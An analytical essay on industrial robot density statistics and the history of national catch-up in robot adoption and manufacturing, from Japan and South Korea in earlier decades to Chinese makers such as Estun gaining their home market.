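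Papers still cite the old figures. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, July 2026), a review, gives China's density as 470, "surpassing Germany and Japan", and treats it as a sign that coordinated national strategies give a competitive advantage. *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (Bethel, Christensen and colleagues, October 2026) puts China ahead of the United States by 322 to 274, the published figures for 2021, which it takes from a 2023 white paper. It therefore overstates how densely China uses robots. The same passage also understates how many China is buying, because it puts robot sales there at roughly four times those in the United States, and in 2025 they were nine times.

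### Why South Korea's density fell

South Korea is still the most automated country by a wide margin, but its density fell from 1,220 to 1,066 in a year. The IFR's November 2026 release, as Interempresas reported it, doesn't explain why. The cause can't be a fall in the number of robots, which must have grown slightly. South Korean factories installed 30,000 in 2025, while the roughly 21,000 they had bought in 2013 dropped out of the count under the 12-year rule.

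That leaves the number of employees. With about 400,000 robots, a density of 1,220 implies 3.3 million manufacturing employees in 2024, while the 2025 density implies about 3.8 million. South Korean manufacturing did not add half a million employees in one year, so the IFR must have used a different employment series or a corrected one. The 2023 density of 1,012 also implies about 3.8 million employees, so 1,220 is the outlier. From 2023 to 2025, South Korea's density rose by under 3% a year, about what you would expect from a country whose installations have been flat since 2019.

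Singapore's past figures have changed too. The IFR published a density of 918 for 2019, but it later reported that density had grown by 13% a year since 2019 to reach 818 in 2024, which implies a 2019 figure of about 440. The apparent fall from 918 to 818 is probably an artefact of old labour data. For Japan, the same calculation gives 349 for 2019, reasonably close to the 364 that the IFR published at the time.

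A 10 or 20% difference in robot density is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in adoption, whether the comparison is between two countries or between two editions for the same country.

### When would China reach the leaders?

If two countries' densities each grow at a steady rate, the time until the follower reaches the leader is

t = ln(D_L / D_F) / ln((1 + g_F) / (1 + g_L))

where D_L and D_F are the densities of the leader and the follower, and g_L and g_F are their yearly growth rates. In 2024 China had 166 and was growing by 17%, and Germany had 449 and was growing by 5%. The ratio of the two densities is 2.70, so t = 0.995 / 0.108, or 9.2 years. For the United States, with 307 and growth of 4%, it is 5.2 years.

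The 2025 figures allow an update. China's density grew by 16%, Germany's by 4.5% and America's by 5%.

| | China reaches Germany | China reaches the United States |
|---|---|---|
| From 2024 figures | 9.2 years (2033) | 5.2 years (2029) |
| From 2025 figures | 8.3 years (2033) | 5.2 years (2030) |

A year later, the expected date for Germany is the same. The United States is still five years away, because its own density grew faster than before.

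These dates assume that Chinese density keeps growing by 16% a year, and it probably won't. China had about 2.3 million robots at the end of 2025. If its manufacturing workforce stays the same size, growth of 16% a year would take the stock to about 3.6 million at the end of 2028 and require another 570,000 in 2029. Factories would also have to replace the robots installed in 2017, which the 12-year rule retires in 2029. Altogether they would need to install about 700,000 robots that year, while IFR expects 806,000 installations worldwide.

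The IFR's forecast for China is much lower. Xinhua reported that the IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by an average of 5 to 10% a year through 2029, which would mean 430,000 to 520,000 installations that year. At either end of that range, China's density would be about 300 in 2029, while American density, growing by 4 or 5% a year, would be 380 to 390. China's density would by then be growing by roughly 10% a year, so it would reach the American level in the mid-2030s or later. It would pass the EU average in about 2029, rather than in under two years as the recent trend suggests.

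Slower growth at higher densities is normal. Samantha Mou, an analyst at the research firm Interact Analysis, told Demaitre that high-density markets tend to grow more slowly than low-density ones. The Nelson-Phelps model also predicts this pattern.

China could still catch up sooner. If its manufacturing workforce shrank by 2% a year, as could well happen in an ageing country, its robot density would grow about two percentage points faster with no extra robots. Growth in the leading countries might also stall. German installations fell by 8% in 2025 and have grown by only 2% a year since 2020. All these dates could change if the next edition revises the labour data.

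### What makes factories buy robots

In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), the best-known study of robot adoption, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared how quickly countries aged with how many robots they added between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing by the ratio of workers over 55 to those aged 21 to 55, reasoning that the younger group does most of the physical work in factories and becomes scarce as a country ages.

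Ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption. In countries where the ratio of older to middle-aged workers rose by ten percentage points more than elsewhere, factories added about nine more robots per 10,000 industrial workers. The average increase was about 30.

Robots could hardly have caused the ageing, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found a similar effect when they used birth rates from decades earlier to predict it. The influence of the car industry is harder to rule out, because Germany, Japan and South Korea have all aged quickly and all have large car industries, which buy robots anyway. Acemoglu and Restrepo partly addressed this by comparing industries, and found that ageing countries added the most robots in those that relied most on middle-aged workers and had the most tasks that robots could do. Other factors, including wages, the mix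 of industries and government policy, still account for at least two thirds of the variation between countries.

Rising wages and an ageing population also encourage Chinese factories to buy robots. Grant-Chapman and colleagues judge that commercial reasons like these have mattered even more than government support for the growth of China's robot industry. They may be right, but they don't estimate how many robots factories bought because of a subsidy. Guangzhou was a manufacturing centre before it subsidised robot purchases, so a rise in purchases there after 2014 would not show that the subsidy worked. Testing that would require comparing Guangzhou with similar cities that had no subsidy or introduced one later.

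A robot pays for itself sooner where wages are higher. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 to buy and install and does the work of one person. If that person costs the firm $60,000 a year, the robot pays for itself in 20 months. If the person costs $15,000 a year, it takes nearly seven years. A country with low wages should therefore have fewer robots per worker, and comparing density without accounting for wages will overstate how far behind its factories are.

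Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, adjusted for this by estimating how many robots each country should have at its wage level and comparing that with the actual number. His 2023 article, *Chinese Manufacturers Use 12 Times More Robots Than U.S. Manufacturers When Controlling for Wages*, relied on China's old density figures. Those figures were a little over three times too high, so the multiple should be nearer four than twelve.

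That would still put China well ahead of the United States in robot adoption after accounting for wages, and China's low density would mostly reflect cheap labour. The wage figure may also need correcting, because private firms in China pay less on average than the urban non-private units. If Atkinson's wage data came from the same narrow group of employers as the old employment data, the true average wage is lower, so the expected number of robots is smaller and the multiple goes back up.

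## How did Japan and South Korea catch up?

Rising wages also did much to put Japan ahead of the United States. In 1970 an average robot in Japan cost as much as employing a worker for 4.6 years. By 1978 that had fallen to 1.7 years, because pay had tripled while robot prices had hardly changed. These figures come from a study of Japan's industrial policy by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, in the early 1980s. By then Japan had about half of the world's industrial robots, some fifteen years after importing its first.

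### From one imported robot to an industry

George Devol founded Unimation in 1956, according to the Computer History Museum, and General Motors (GM) put the first industrial robot to work in a New Jersey plant in 1961. Unimation's robots were hydraulic, meaning that pressurised fluid moved their joints.

Japan's first robot arrived in 1967 and went to a factory in the Toyota group, according to *Competitive Position of U.S. Producers of Robotics in Domestic and World Markets* (Hogge and Cutchin, 1983), a report for the US International Trade Commission. Several Japanese firms proposed a joint venture to Unimation that year. Japan's electrical companies knew more about controlling machines, but Kawasaki Robotics recounts that Kawasaki Aircraft won over Unimation's head, Joseph Engelberger, with its engineering record and its managers' enthusiasm. The two firms signed a licence in October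 1968 that gave Kawasaki the rights to Unimation's patents and processes.

The GAO dates Japanese robot production from 1968, and Kawasaki Robotics dates its own from 1969. The later date is more plausible for a robot in the modern sense, because the licence was signed so late in 1968. Other Japanese firms also bought in technology, including Kobe Steel, which licensed paint-spraying robots from a Norwegian maker in 1973.

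At first, Japanese robot makers installed most of their robots in their own factories, where their engineers learned what broke and customers could see the robots doing real work. The oil crisis stopped a rush of new entrants in the early 1970s, and production began to grow rapidly in 1976. By 1980 Japan had about 140 makers, and the three largest accounted for only 13% of output by value.

### Passing the United States, then Sweden

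Japanese robot counts from this period need correcting because the country's industry association included hand-operated manipulators and machines that repeat one fixed sequence. Tani (1987), in *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration*, removed both and compiled figures for eight countries.

| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 1974 | 1980 | 1981 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
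| Japan | 0.8 | 12.6 | 18.2 | 55.5 |
| Sweden | 1.3 | 13.1 | 15.8 | 35.7 |
| United States | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| West Germany | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 8.8 |

Japan had more robots than the United States by 1974, seven years after its first import, but the numbers were so small (1,200 to about 1,000) that a modest counting error could reverse the order. By 1976 Japan's lead was clear, with 3,600 robots to 2,000 in the United States. Sweden led in robot density until Japan passed it in 1981.

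Hogge and Cutchin still put Sweden first in 1983, with one robot for every 1,000 workers against one for every 4,000 in Japan. The ratio for Japan can't be right, because they also counted 31,900 robots there, which would imply 128 million workers, more than Japan's entire population.

Tani found that robot density was growing by about 47% a year in all six of the larger countries, so each country's position could be expressed as the number of years it lagged behind Japan. The lag was 4.3 years for the United States, 4.9 for West Germany and 7.5 for Britain. In 1985 Japan's density was seven times that of the United States, even though the United States was only four or five years behind.

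### Why Japanese firms bought more robots

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 large American firms and 75 Japanese ones about when they started using robots and how many they had. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, reported that half of the major potential users in an American industry had started using robots about 12 years after the first use in that industry, compared with about 8 years in Japan. These averages aren't fully comparable because they cover ten American industries and only four Japanese ones. In Mansfield's statistical model, the whole difference was due to Japan's later start, an "advantage of backwardness" that let its firms learn from earlier experience abroad.

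The larger difference emerged after firms bought their first robot. In 1985 Japanese firms in the sample used four to eight times as many robots per employee as American firms in the same industry. (Mansfield also cites Kenneth Flamm's 1986 study, *International Differences in Industrial Robot Use*, on this comparison.) A considerable part of the difference came from the return managers demanded. Japanese firms often bought robots that would return 20% a year, while American firms frequently insisted on 30% or more. A $100,000 robot that saved $25,000 a year would return 25%, which was enough for many Japanese firms but too low for many American ones.

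Mansfield estimated that Japanese firms would have used at least 50% fewer robots if they had applied American hurdle rates. Half of Japan's robot use would still have been two to four times the American level, so hurdle rates probably don't explain the whole gap. The rates may have differed because American firms overestimated their cost of capital, or because capital really cost them more.

Tani found that hourly pay accounted for about 80% of the variation in robot density in 1984 across the seven countries other than the United States. Adding the United States, which had the highest pay and a low density, reduced the figure to 19%. Part of the anomaly came from the strong dollar of 1984, which inflated American wages in the comparison, and eight countries are too few to support a firm conclusion.

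American factories also had practical reasons to adopt robots slowly. More than 90% of new robots there had to work alongside equipment that was 10 to 20 years old, according to Hogge and Cutchin, and installation cost 1.75 to 5 times as much as the robot. The US Commerce Department's 1991 *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* adds that unskilled labour was plentiful and cheaper than robots, and that unions tended to oppose automation.

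### Japanese government support came late

The Association for Advancing Automation, the trade association for American robotics, told a US government investigation of imports that the country lost its leadership to Japan, and later China, because it lacked a national strategy (*A3 Section 232 Public Comment*). The dates don't fit this explanation well in Japan's case. The GAO found that Japan's robot industry developed with little or no government help until the late 1970s. A 1971 law made robot makers eligible for tax and financial assistance, but the one research project it led to, an unmanned factory, proved too ambitious and ended within a few years. Japan had already passed the United States in the number of robots by 1976.

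Serious support began in 1980. The new Japan Robot Leasing Company (JAROL) bought robots from its member firms and leased them mostly to small and medium-sized manufacturers. It borrowed about 60% of its operating funds at low interest from the state-run Japan Development Bank. Firms that bought computerised robots could also write off an extra 13% of the price in the first year, and small firms could borrow cheaply to buy robots for dirty or dangerous work.

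JAROL leased out 435 robots in 1981 and about 790 in 1982, while Japan's total rose by about 6,750 and 10,900, according to Tani's figures, so it supplied at most around 7% of the additional robots. The tax allowance was open to far more buyers and may have mattered more. But Japan's robot density grew by 46% a year in the two years before 1980 and by 45% a year in the four years after, so the new measures didn't visibly speed up this growth. They may have prevented a slowdown, and they probably helped small firms, which private leasing companies often avoided.

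### How Japanese makers took the American market

In 1982, 13 years after Kawasaki built its first robot, Japanese makers shipped $599 million worth of robots and American makers shipped $143 million worth. Hogge and Cutchin believed that up to 80% of the Japanese total met the American definition of a robot, but Japan would have been well ahead even at 40%.

Most of those robots stayed in Japan. In the United States, imports made up only 11% of robot purchases by value in 1982. Hogge and Cutchin found foreign robots cheaper in five of the eight categories they compared, but judged that American makers still had the overall advantage at home, with better service, quicker supply of spare parts and better performance in at least two categories.

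By 1989 imports had at least 63% of the American market. Mansfield's survey of robot makers suggests one reason. Japanese makers developed a new robot 20 to 30% faster than American makers, with about 10% fewer resources. They spent 23% of the cost on tooling and manufacturing equipment and 10% on marketing before launch, compared with 4% and 37% for American makers. In both countries the fast-growing robot makers spent more on equipment and less on marketing than the slow-growing ones, so the pattern isn't only a national difference. But fast growers would have more reason to build factories, so the spending may partly be a result of their growth.

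Japanese robots were also simpler. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, quotes an American government report from the 1980s that described early American robots as complex, expensive and in need of frequent maintenance. Japanese firms designed many of their robots for a narrow range of jobs in their own plants.

Then robot makers began switching from hydraulic to electric drives. Hydraulic robots were still the most popular kind in 1983, but they leaked, and they lost accuracy when the fluid's temperature changed. Electric motors avoided both problems. They also suited firms that already made motors and controls, such as Yaskawa, an electric motor company, and Fanuc, which specialised in computer controls for machine tools. Kawasaki started producing an electric robot in 1981. The Commerce Department criticised one large American company, a robot user that had become a producer,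 for pursuing hydraulic robots when the market had moved decisively to electric ones.

GM, the largest robot user in the United States, and the Japanese robot maker Fanuc set up a joint venture, GMFanuc, in 1982, partly because Fanuc wanted access to American software. Every robot GM bought from the venture left fewer sales for other producers. American producers had by then built capacity for 6,800 robots a year, expecting a boom that didn't come, and in 1983 they used less than half of it. The median producer lost 42% of its sales revenue in 1982.

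Few American makers tried to compete directly. Some cut costs or moved to more advanced models, and others reduced capacity and imported robots, adding their own software and accessories. Between 1984 and 1989, shipments of American-made robots fell by a third, from $226 million to $151 million, while imports doubled. Westinghouse, which had bought Unimation, and the machine tool maker Cincinnati Milacron both left the industry. The Commerce Department concluded that the United States was "nearly out of the industrial robot business". Fanuc bought GM's share of their joint venture in 1992.

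### Invention took longer

Unimation had licensed its technology to Japan for a fee, and American robot makers received far more in royalties from abroad in 1979–83 than they paid. Kawasaki was still licensing technology from American robot firms in 1985, a year before it ended its partnership with Unimation and turned to in-house development. Mansfield found no sign that Japanese robot makers were more effective at research, but their advantage grew as a product got closer to the market.

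One example is the direct-drive robot, whose motors turn the joints without gears. Two Japanese scientists, Haruhiko Asada and Takeo Kanade, did most of the work on the first experimental one, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 1981. Adept, a Californian firm founded by former Unimation employees, sold the first commercial version in 1984. In 1986 the Japanese company NSK bought the firm that made Adept's motors and moved production to Japan, and Adept later built the motors under a Japanese licence.

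It's hard to say when Japan reached parity in invention. It had not clearly done so by the late 1980s, twenty years after the Kawasaki licence, but from 2007 to 2018 it filed almost a third of the world's international patent applications for industrial robots.

### Why German and Swedish makers survived

West Germany had almost no robots in the early 1970s and knew it was behind. Ten years later it had about 50 robot makers, the largest of which was Volkswagen, its biggest car company. Another German firm started with a foreign licence but dropped it to develop its own robots. Sweden's leading maker was ASEA, a heavy electrical equipment company that had sold electric robots since the mid-1970s. In 1988 ASEA merged with Brown Boveri of Switzerland to form ABB, based in Zurich, which gave Switzerland one of the world's largest robot makers.

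Demand at home helps to explain Sweden's success, since its factories used robots more densely than any other country's until 1981. It doesn't explain West Germany's success, because West Germany had 11.6 robots per 10,000 employees in 1985, hardly more than the 10.4 in the United States.

Government money is a more likely explanation, although the sums were small. The West German government had put about $32 million into 46 research projects on robotics and related technologies since 1974. The US Defense Department spent almost as much in 1982 alone on projects such as sensors and artificial intelligence. But the Commerce Department complained that most American government support went to space and military projects with little direct commercial use.

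The choices of the largest customers probably mattered more. Volkswagen built its own robots, whereas GM went into business with Fanuc. ASEA also benefited from being an electrical company when robots became electric. European makers had more time, too. In 1983, Japanese firms were not yet a large factor in the European market, but Japan already supplied more than half of American robot imports by value. Still, being European was not enough by itself, since in Britain subsidiaries of American companies were more important than domestic makers.

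### South Korea bought its way to the top

By 2015 South Korea was well ahead of Japan and Germany in robot density. It has large, well-financed companies, such as Hyundai and Samsung, in cars and electronics, the two industries where robots usually pay off first. High wages alone don't explain why these companies bought so many robots. *Robots and International Economic Development* (2021), from ITIF, a Washington think tank, ranked South Korea first in robot use in 2017 both before and after adjusting for wages.

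Korean robot makers have not kept pace with their customers. The South Korean government passed a law to promote robots in 2008 and has issued five-year plans since. In its December 2023 strategy, the trade ministry put the share of key robot components made in South Korea at 44% and set a target of 80% by 2030. The percentage depends on which parts count as key, but it means the industry was still importing more than half of those parts after decades of building robots.

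Korean robot makers, like the country's toolmakers before them, probably lacked demanding customers at home. A Korean car plant that needed welding robots in the 1990s could get proven ones from Japan or Europe, and had little reason to be the first to buy a local design. Early Japanese makers had a reliable first customer because they often used their own robots.

| | Start | Parity | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
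| Japan, adoption | 1967 | by 1976 with the United States, 1981 with Sweden | at most 9, then 14 |
| Japan, production | 1969 | by 1982 in sales, by 1989 in the American market | at most 13, then at most 20 |
| Japan, invention | 1969 | after the late 1980s | about 20 or more |
| South Korea, adoption | about 1980 | by 2015 | at most 35 |
| South Korea, production | 1980s | not yet | about 40 so far |

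The Korean starting dates are approximate. The comparison of adoption times is also a little unfair to South Korea, which had to reach a much higher robot density than Japan did. Japan passed Sweden at 18 robots per 10,000 employees.

### Did a window open?

Japan's case fits the theory of windows of opportunity, but the three kinds of window (demand, technology and government support) opened at different times. Rising wages and fears of labour shortages came first and explain Japan's early lead in adoption. Electric drive can't explain that lead, because Japan passed the United States in the 1970s, when most robots were still hydraulic, but it later helped Japanese makers compete for customers abroad. The recession of the early 1980s also helped them, by hitting American producers just after those producers had expanded. Government support was the weakest of the three, and Japan had done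 most of its catching up with the United States by 1980.

American firms had the same opportunity to switch to electric robots, and a Swedish company did so before Kawasaki, so the technology alone doesn't explain why the Americans lost. Their customers required high returns on investment, which kept the home market small, and their largest customer chose a foreign partner.

South Korea had an enormous boom in demand for robots, but Korean makers didn't take the lead. Electric arms were a mature product by then, and Japanese and European makers could supply as many as Korean factories wanted. A boom in home demand does little to help local makers if foreign firms can fill the orders with better machines.

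## How did Chinese robot makers win over half their home market?

For years Chinese factories, like Korean ones, bought most of their robots from foreign makers. Chinese makers supplied 28% of the robots installed in China in 2014, according to *Robotics installation* (Tong, 2025). By 2020 their share had reached only 30%, on IFR figures, but it almost doubled over the next four years.

| | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
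|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese makers' share | 30% | 47% | 57% | 55% |
| Robots from Chinese makers | 51,000 | 130,000 | 170,000 | 195,000 |
| Robots from foreign makers | 120,000 | 146,000 | 125,000 | 159,000 |

The 2020 robot counts use a market total of 171,500 from Estun's *Global Offering*, the Nanjing robot maker's prospectus for its early 2026 share sale in Hong Kong. Most of the other counts are calculated from IFR shares and growth rates.

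Annual robot installations in China grew by about 124,000 between 2020 and 2024, and Chinese makers supplied about 118,000 of that increase. Foreign makers sold roughly as many robots in China in 2024 as in 2020. So Chinese firms won their majority mainly by supplying new demand, although they also took existing business in 2024, when foreign sales fell by about 21,000.

### Where Chinese robots sell

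The average combines industries with very different shares. The 2024 shares and installations come from the IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), and the 2025 changes for food and textiles come from Popa (2026), *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Industry | Installed in 2024 | Chinese makers' share | Change in installations, 2025 |
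|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 83,000 | 59% | +16% |
| Cars | 57,200 | 31% | +38% |
| Metal and machinery | 54,600 | 90% | +44% |
| Food and drink | 8,900 | 80% | −37% |
| Textiles, leather and clothing | 5,700 | 100% | −92% |
| Everything else | 85,600 | just under half | about +10% |

(The IFR's release of May 2026 puts the metal and machinery share at 85%.)

Chinese makers are weakest in the car industry, which has used robots longest and where a breakdown costs the most. Grant-Chapman and colleagues describe a car factory in Chongqing that assembles a car every 60 seconds. If a welding arm there stopped the line for an hour, the factory could lose 60 cars' worth of output, many times the money it saved by buying a cheaper arm.

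Collaborative robots, or cobots, are light arms designed to work safely near people. Chinese makers took over this part of the market early. UBS's *Cobots* puts Chinese makers' share of the Chinese cobot market at 35% in 2017 and 73% in 2021, when they still had less than half of the overall industrial robot market. Cobots carry small loads and need less precision than a car plant's welding robots, so newcomers had less to match. UBS judged that Chinese makers had substantially narrowed the gap in hardware but still lagged in supporting software.

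### Why the share fell in 2025

Chinese makers' share of the home market dropped by about two percentage points in 2025, when installations fell sharply in food and textiles, two industries that bought mostly Chinese robots. If installations in those industries had stayed at their 2024 level, Chinese makers would have sold about 7,900 more robots and had 56% of the market, so the decline in those industries seems to explain nearly half of the lost share.

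But metal and machinery firms, which buy about nine in ten of their robots from Chinese makers, installed 24,000 more than the year before, more than making up for the decline in food and textiles. Car makers, which mostly buy foreign robots, installed 22,000 more. If Chinese makers had kept their 2024 share in every industry, they would have sold about 200,000 robots in 2025, or 56.5% of the market. So the changing mix of industries explains only about half a percentage point of the fall, and the rest happened because foreign makers won back customers within industries.

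Foreign makers didn't win back many sales. Chinese makers sold about 5,000 fewer robots than this calculation predicts, or 1.5% of the market, and errors in the industry shares could account for much of that gap. Chinese makers probably didn't make another big gain in car plants, where their share rose by nine percentage points in 2024. A second rise of that size would have meant 14,000 more robots sold to car makers, which is hard to fit into a total increase of 25,000 when metal firms alone probably account for more than 20,000.

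The textile figures also weaken an argument by Grant-Chapman and colleagues, who took the lack of foreign competition in newly automating industries as an early sign that Chinese firms were innovating their way into new markets, perhaps with first-mover advantages. The textile industry cut its purchases by 92% in a year, so it was probably not a lasting market. The earlier sales look more like a few large orders, or sales that were classified differently the next year.

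### From foreign plants to harder jobs

Grant-Chapman and colleagues write that foreign robot makers manufacturing in China built up many of the supply chains that Chinese firms later adopted and improved. ABB, Fanuc and KUKA have long operated there, according to IntelliNews' *China installs more industrial robots than rest of world combined*. A supplier that has learned to machine a casting to ABB's tolerances can sell a similar casting to a local start-up. Grant-Chapman and colleagues also cite an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States, because of these local suppliers.

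Cheap parts let Chinese companies make cheap robots, which appealed to firms that had never bought one. Liao argues in the newsletter essay *Inside China's Robot Export Breakout* that many small and medium-sized manufacturers could not afford imported systems but could afford simpler Chinese ones. For a firm that wants to stack boxes or load a press, a less precise arm may be good enough. UBS calculated that cobots pay for themselves in under two years. For a cobot that replaces a worker who costs $15,000 a year, that means the whole installation must cost less than $30,000.

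New industries also helped. Worldwide shipments of robots to makers of solar panels rose from 7,800 in 2020 to 25,400 in 2024, and shipments to makers of vehicle batteries doubled to 31,900. Japanese and European robot makers had decades of experience with car bodies but no such head start in battery factories. Estun became the largest supplier of robots to China's battery industry, with 16.9% of shipments, and to the solar industry worldwide, with 11%. South Korea's robot boom came from the car and electronics industries, where the foreign makers were already strong.

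Chinese robot makers next turned to more demanding customers. They supplied 22% of the robots that car makers in China bought in 2023 and 31% in 2024. Estun says it was the first Chinese maker to have its robots certified under the international safety standard for industrial robots by TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, and that the certification opened up sales to car makers. Estun's largest customer accounted for 5.5% of its revenue in 2022 and 18% in the first nine months of 2025.

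This fits the theory of windows of opportunity fairly well. This was a demand window, and Chinese makers could use it because they had spent the previous decade selling robots for easier jobs.

### Estun's rise and its losses

Estun traces its history to 1993. In 2001 it launched its first servo drive, the device that powers and regulates a robot's motors, and in 2010 it built its first industrial robot. It listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange in 2015, then bought the British controller maker Trio in 2017 and the German welding robot maker Cloos in 2020.

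Estun's shipments first passed 10,000 robots a year in 2021. Estun (2024) reported shipping 24,000 in China in 2023, and its prospectus gives 28,100 for 2024. In the first half of 2025 it shipped 16,400 robots in China, against 15,600 for a Japanese company whose description matches Fanuc. (The prospectus doesn't name Estun's rivals, but it gives when and where they were founded, which makes the large ones easy to identify.) Estun became the first Chinese firm to lead the market, 15 years after its first robot.

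Profits have not risen with market share. Estun lost 818 million yuan (about $115 million) in 2024 on revenue of 4 billion yuan. It would have lost money even without a 360 million yuan write-down of companies it had bought, including Trio and Cloos. Estun blamed the write-down on weak demand from those companies' customers. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, fell from 32.9% in 2022 to 28.3% in 2024. Its revenue from robots sold on their own fell by 15% in 2024 even though it shipped about 17% more robots in China, which suggests that its average price fell by more than a quarter. Customers took 215 days to pay, up from 135 two years earlier, partly because Estun offered easier credit to win large accounts.

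Estun returned to profit in 2025, but earned only 42 million yuan on revenue of 4.9 billion, a margin of less than 1%. Its *2025 Annual Report* warns of rising overcapacity and fiercer price competition, with Chinese robot output growing much faster than installations. Yicai Global's *China's industrial robots seek a high-end breakthrough* describes a price war in 2024, when a six-axis arm that could lift six kilograms cost a little over 20,000 yuan (about $2,800) and some sellers on Alibaba quoted less than 10,000.

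### Midea and KUKA

Companies in a follower nation can also catch up by buying a leading foreign company. KUKA, a German company, is one of the world's four largest robot makers. In 2016 Midea, a Chinese appliance maker, bought about 95% of it in a deal that valued KUKA at roughly €4.5 billion. German ministers looked for a European buyer and found none. American regulators cleared the sale after KUKA agreed to sell its US aerospace business. Germany tightened its rules on foreign takeovers the following year. Midea bought out the remaining shareholders in 2022.

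The purchase makes it unclear whether KUKA counts as a Chinese robot maker. KUKA sold 24,000 robots in China in 2024, about 8% of the market. Frost & Sullivan, the research firm Estun paid for the market data in its prospectus, leaves KUKA out of its ranking of Chinese makers. The IFR doesn't specify in its releases how it classifies KUKA. If it treats KUKA as foreign, Chinese-owned firms had about 65% of the Chinese market in 2024. If it counts KUKA as Chinese, firms founded in China had only about 49%.

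Midea gained a frontier producer overnight, but the deal is weak evidence of how quickly Chinese engineers learned to build good robots. Absorptive capacity, the ability to make use of outside knowledge, is hard to buy, as Cohen and Levinthal argued. Eight years after the deal, the Chinese firms closest to the leaders in unit sales at home were Estun and Inovance, a Shenzhen maker of motor drives, neither of which Midea owns. Estun did buy foreign firms, including Trio, whose controllers it combined with its own servo drives. But it had been making servo drives for 16 years by then, so it already had people who could use Trio's knowledge.

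### What the plans and subsidies did

According to Xinhua, IFR president Jane Heffner credits the national robotics strategy that began ten years ago with China's success in modernising its industry. Grant-Chapman and colleagues trace the policy back to 2014, when Xi Jinping began calling for robotics to be a priority. Made in China 2025, the 2015 industrial plan, listed robotics among ten strategic technologies. Five-year plans for the robot industry followed in 2015 and 2021, and a 2023 plan aimed to spread robots across the economy. The industry has met or exceeded most of the targets set for 2025.

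The timing doesn't fit well with the claim that policy caused the rise in market share. Between 2014 and 2020, the first years of the strategy, the Chinese share rose by only two points. The largest known sums came in late 2024 and early 2025, when the government allocated more than $20 billion to the robotics industry, according to a Reuters report cited by Grant-Chapman and colleagues. Chinese makers had already passed half the market by then. The total also includes loans, tax credits and state venture capital, and it covers humanoid robots as well as industrial ones, so it can't be treated as $20 billion in grants to makers of factory robots.

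It is still plausible that the strategy helped, because factories and engineers take years to develop. Without investments like the robot-building complex Estun opened in Nanjing in 2018, Chinese makers might not have been able to meet the surge in orders in 2021, when the market grew by half. But the evidence for this is as thin as it is for Guangzhou's purchase subsidies.

Policy probably had a clearer effect on the number of competitors. Provinces and cities provide much of the financing, and Beijing and Guangzhou have each launched a fund of 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) for robotics. A city that has funded a robot maker has reason to keep it in business, which would help explain why prices fell so far and even the market leader earns so little.

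### What the export figures count

Grant-Chapman and colleagues argue that the true test of Chinese makers is whether they can compete abroad. They appear to be passing it, at least by total exports. In 2025 China became a net exporter of industrial robots for the first time, after its foreign sales rose by 48.7%, according to Jiemian's *Chinese robot makers push overseas as China becomes net exporter*.

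Headlines about Chinese robot exports often cover more than factory robots. In the first quarter of 2026, China exported robots worth 11.3 billion yuan, of which 68.5% were cleaning robots and 28% industrial robots, according to CGTN's *China's robotics exports off to good start in Q1* (2026).

Even the industrial category is too broad. Liao reports that China exported 25,375 industrial robots in April 2026, a rate of about 300,000 a year, but factories outside China installed only 249,000 robots from all makers in 2025. Chinese customs must be counting many machines that the IFR leaves out, probably including the mobile robots that carry goods around warehouses, which Liao considers China's first global success in robotics.

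China exports cheaper robots than it imports. In April 2026, exported robots averaged 37,200 yuan each and imported ones 97,000, and China was a net exporter by number but still a net importer by value. The average export price had fallen by almost half in a year, but a single month may not be representative. In the first quarter, export value grew by 42% and volume by only 14.5%, according to the Italian Trade Agency's Beijing office (*Newsletter Machinery & Automotive*, 2026), so the average price rose by about a quarter.

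Many exports also go to customers that Chinese makers already had at home. STEP, a Shanghai robot maker, sells over 1,200 robots a year abroad after following Foxconn, BYD and the glass maker Biel Crystal to their foreign plants. Selling to a BYD factory abroad is weaker evidence of competitiveness than selling to Toyota.

### Will Japan and Europe keep the high end?

The Wire China's *China Is Falling Behind at the Sharp End* describes a growing concern that Chinese firms will do to the robot industry what they did to solar cells, batteries and electric vehicles. It argues that China is good at low-end and mid-range robots, while Japan and Europe remain ahead in advanced ones. Liao expects Chinese makers to start with low prices and large volumes, then move upmarket.

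Chinese robot makers are still far behind in revenue. The figures below are Frost & Sullivan's for 2024 and include the workstations and production lines that each firm sells along with its robots, so the last column does not show robot prices.

| | Robots shipped worldwide | Revenue (billion yuan) | Revenue per robot (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanuc (Japan) | 100,000 | 16.5 | 165,000 |
| KUKA (Germany, owned by Midea) | 51,000 | 8.5 | 167,000 |
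| ABB (Switzerland) | 50,000 | 10.7 | 214,000 |
| Yaskawa (Japan) | 48,000 | 11.3 | 235,000 |
| Estun (China) | 30,000 | 3.0 | 100,000 |

Estun had 9.5% of the Chinese market by units and 2.0% by revenue. The six largest Chinese firms together had 4.6% of worldwide revenue, half of Fanuc's share.

Chinese makers have probably not yet won half their home market by value. Nobody publishes their combined share by value, but it can be estimated from the price gap between foreign and Chinese robots. Fanuc's and Estun's revenue per robot suggests that a foreign robot costs 1.65 times as much as a Chinese one, in which case 55% of units is about 43% of value. Import and export prices suggest a ratio of 2.6, which lowers the share to about 32%. To reach half the market by value, Chinese makers would need 62% of units at the lower ratio and 72% at the higher one.

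Solar panels are an imperfect comparison because they are a standard product that buyers can judge by price per watt, whereas a car maker that chooses the wrong robot risks much more than the robot's price. Lee and Malerba's theory also predicts that leaders in capital goods will be hard to displace. Electric vehicles are a better comparison in one way, since they are complicated and buyers care about quality. But electric technology made much of the old leaders' skill with engines less valuable, and no new technology has done the same for industrial arms.

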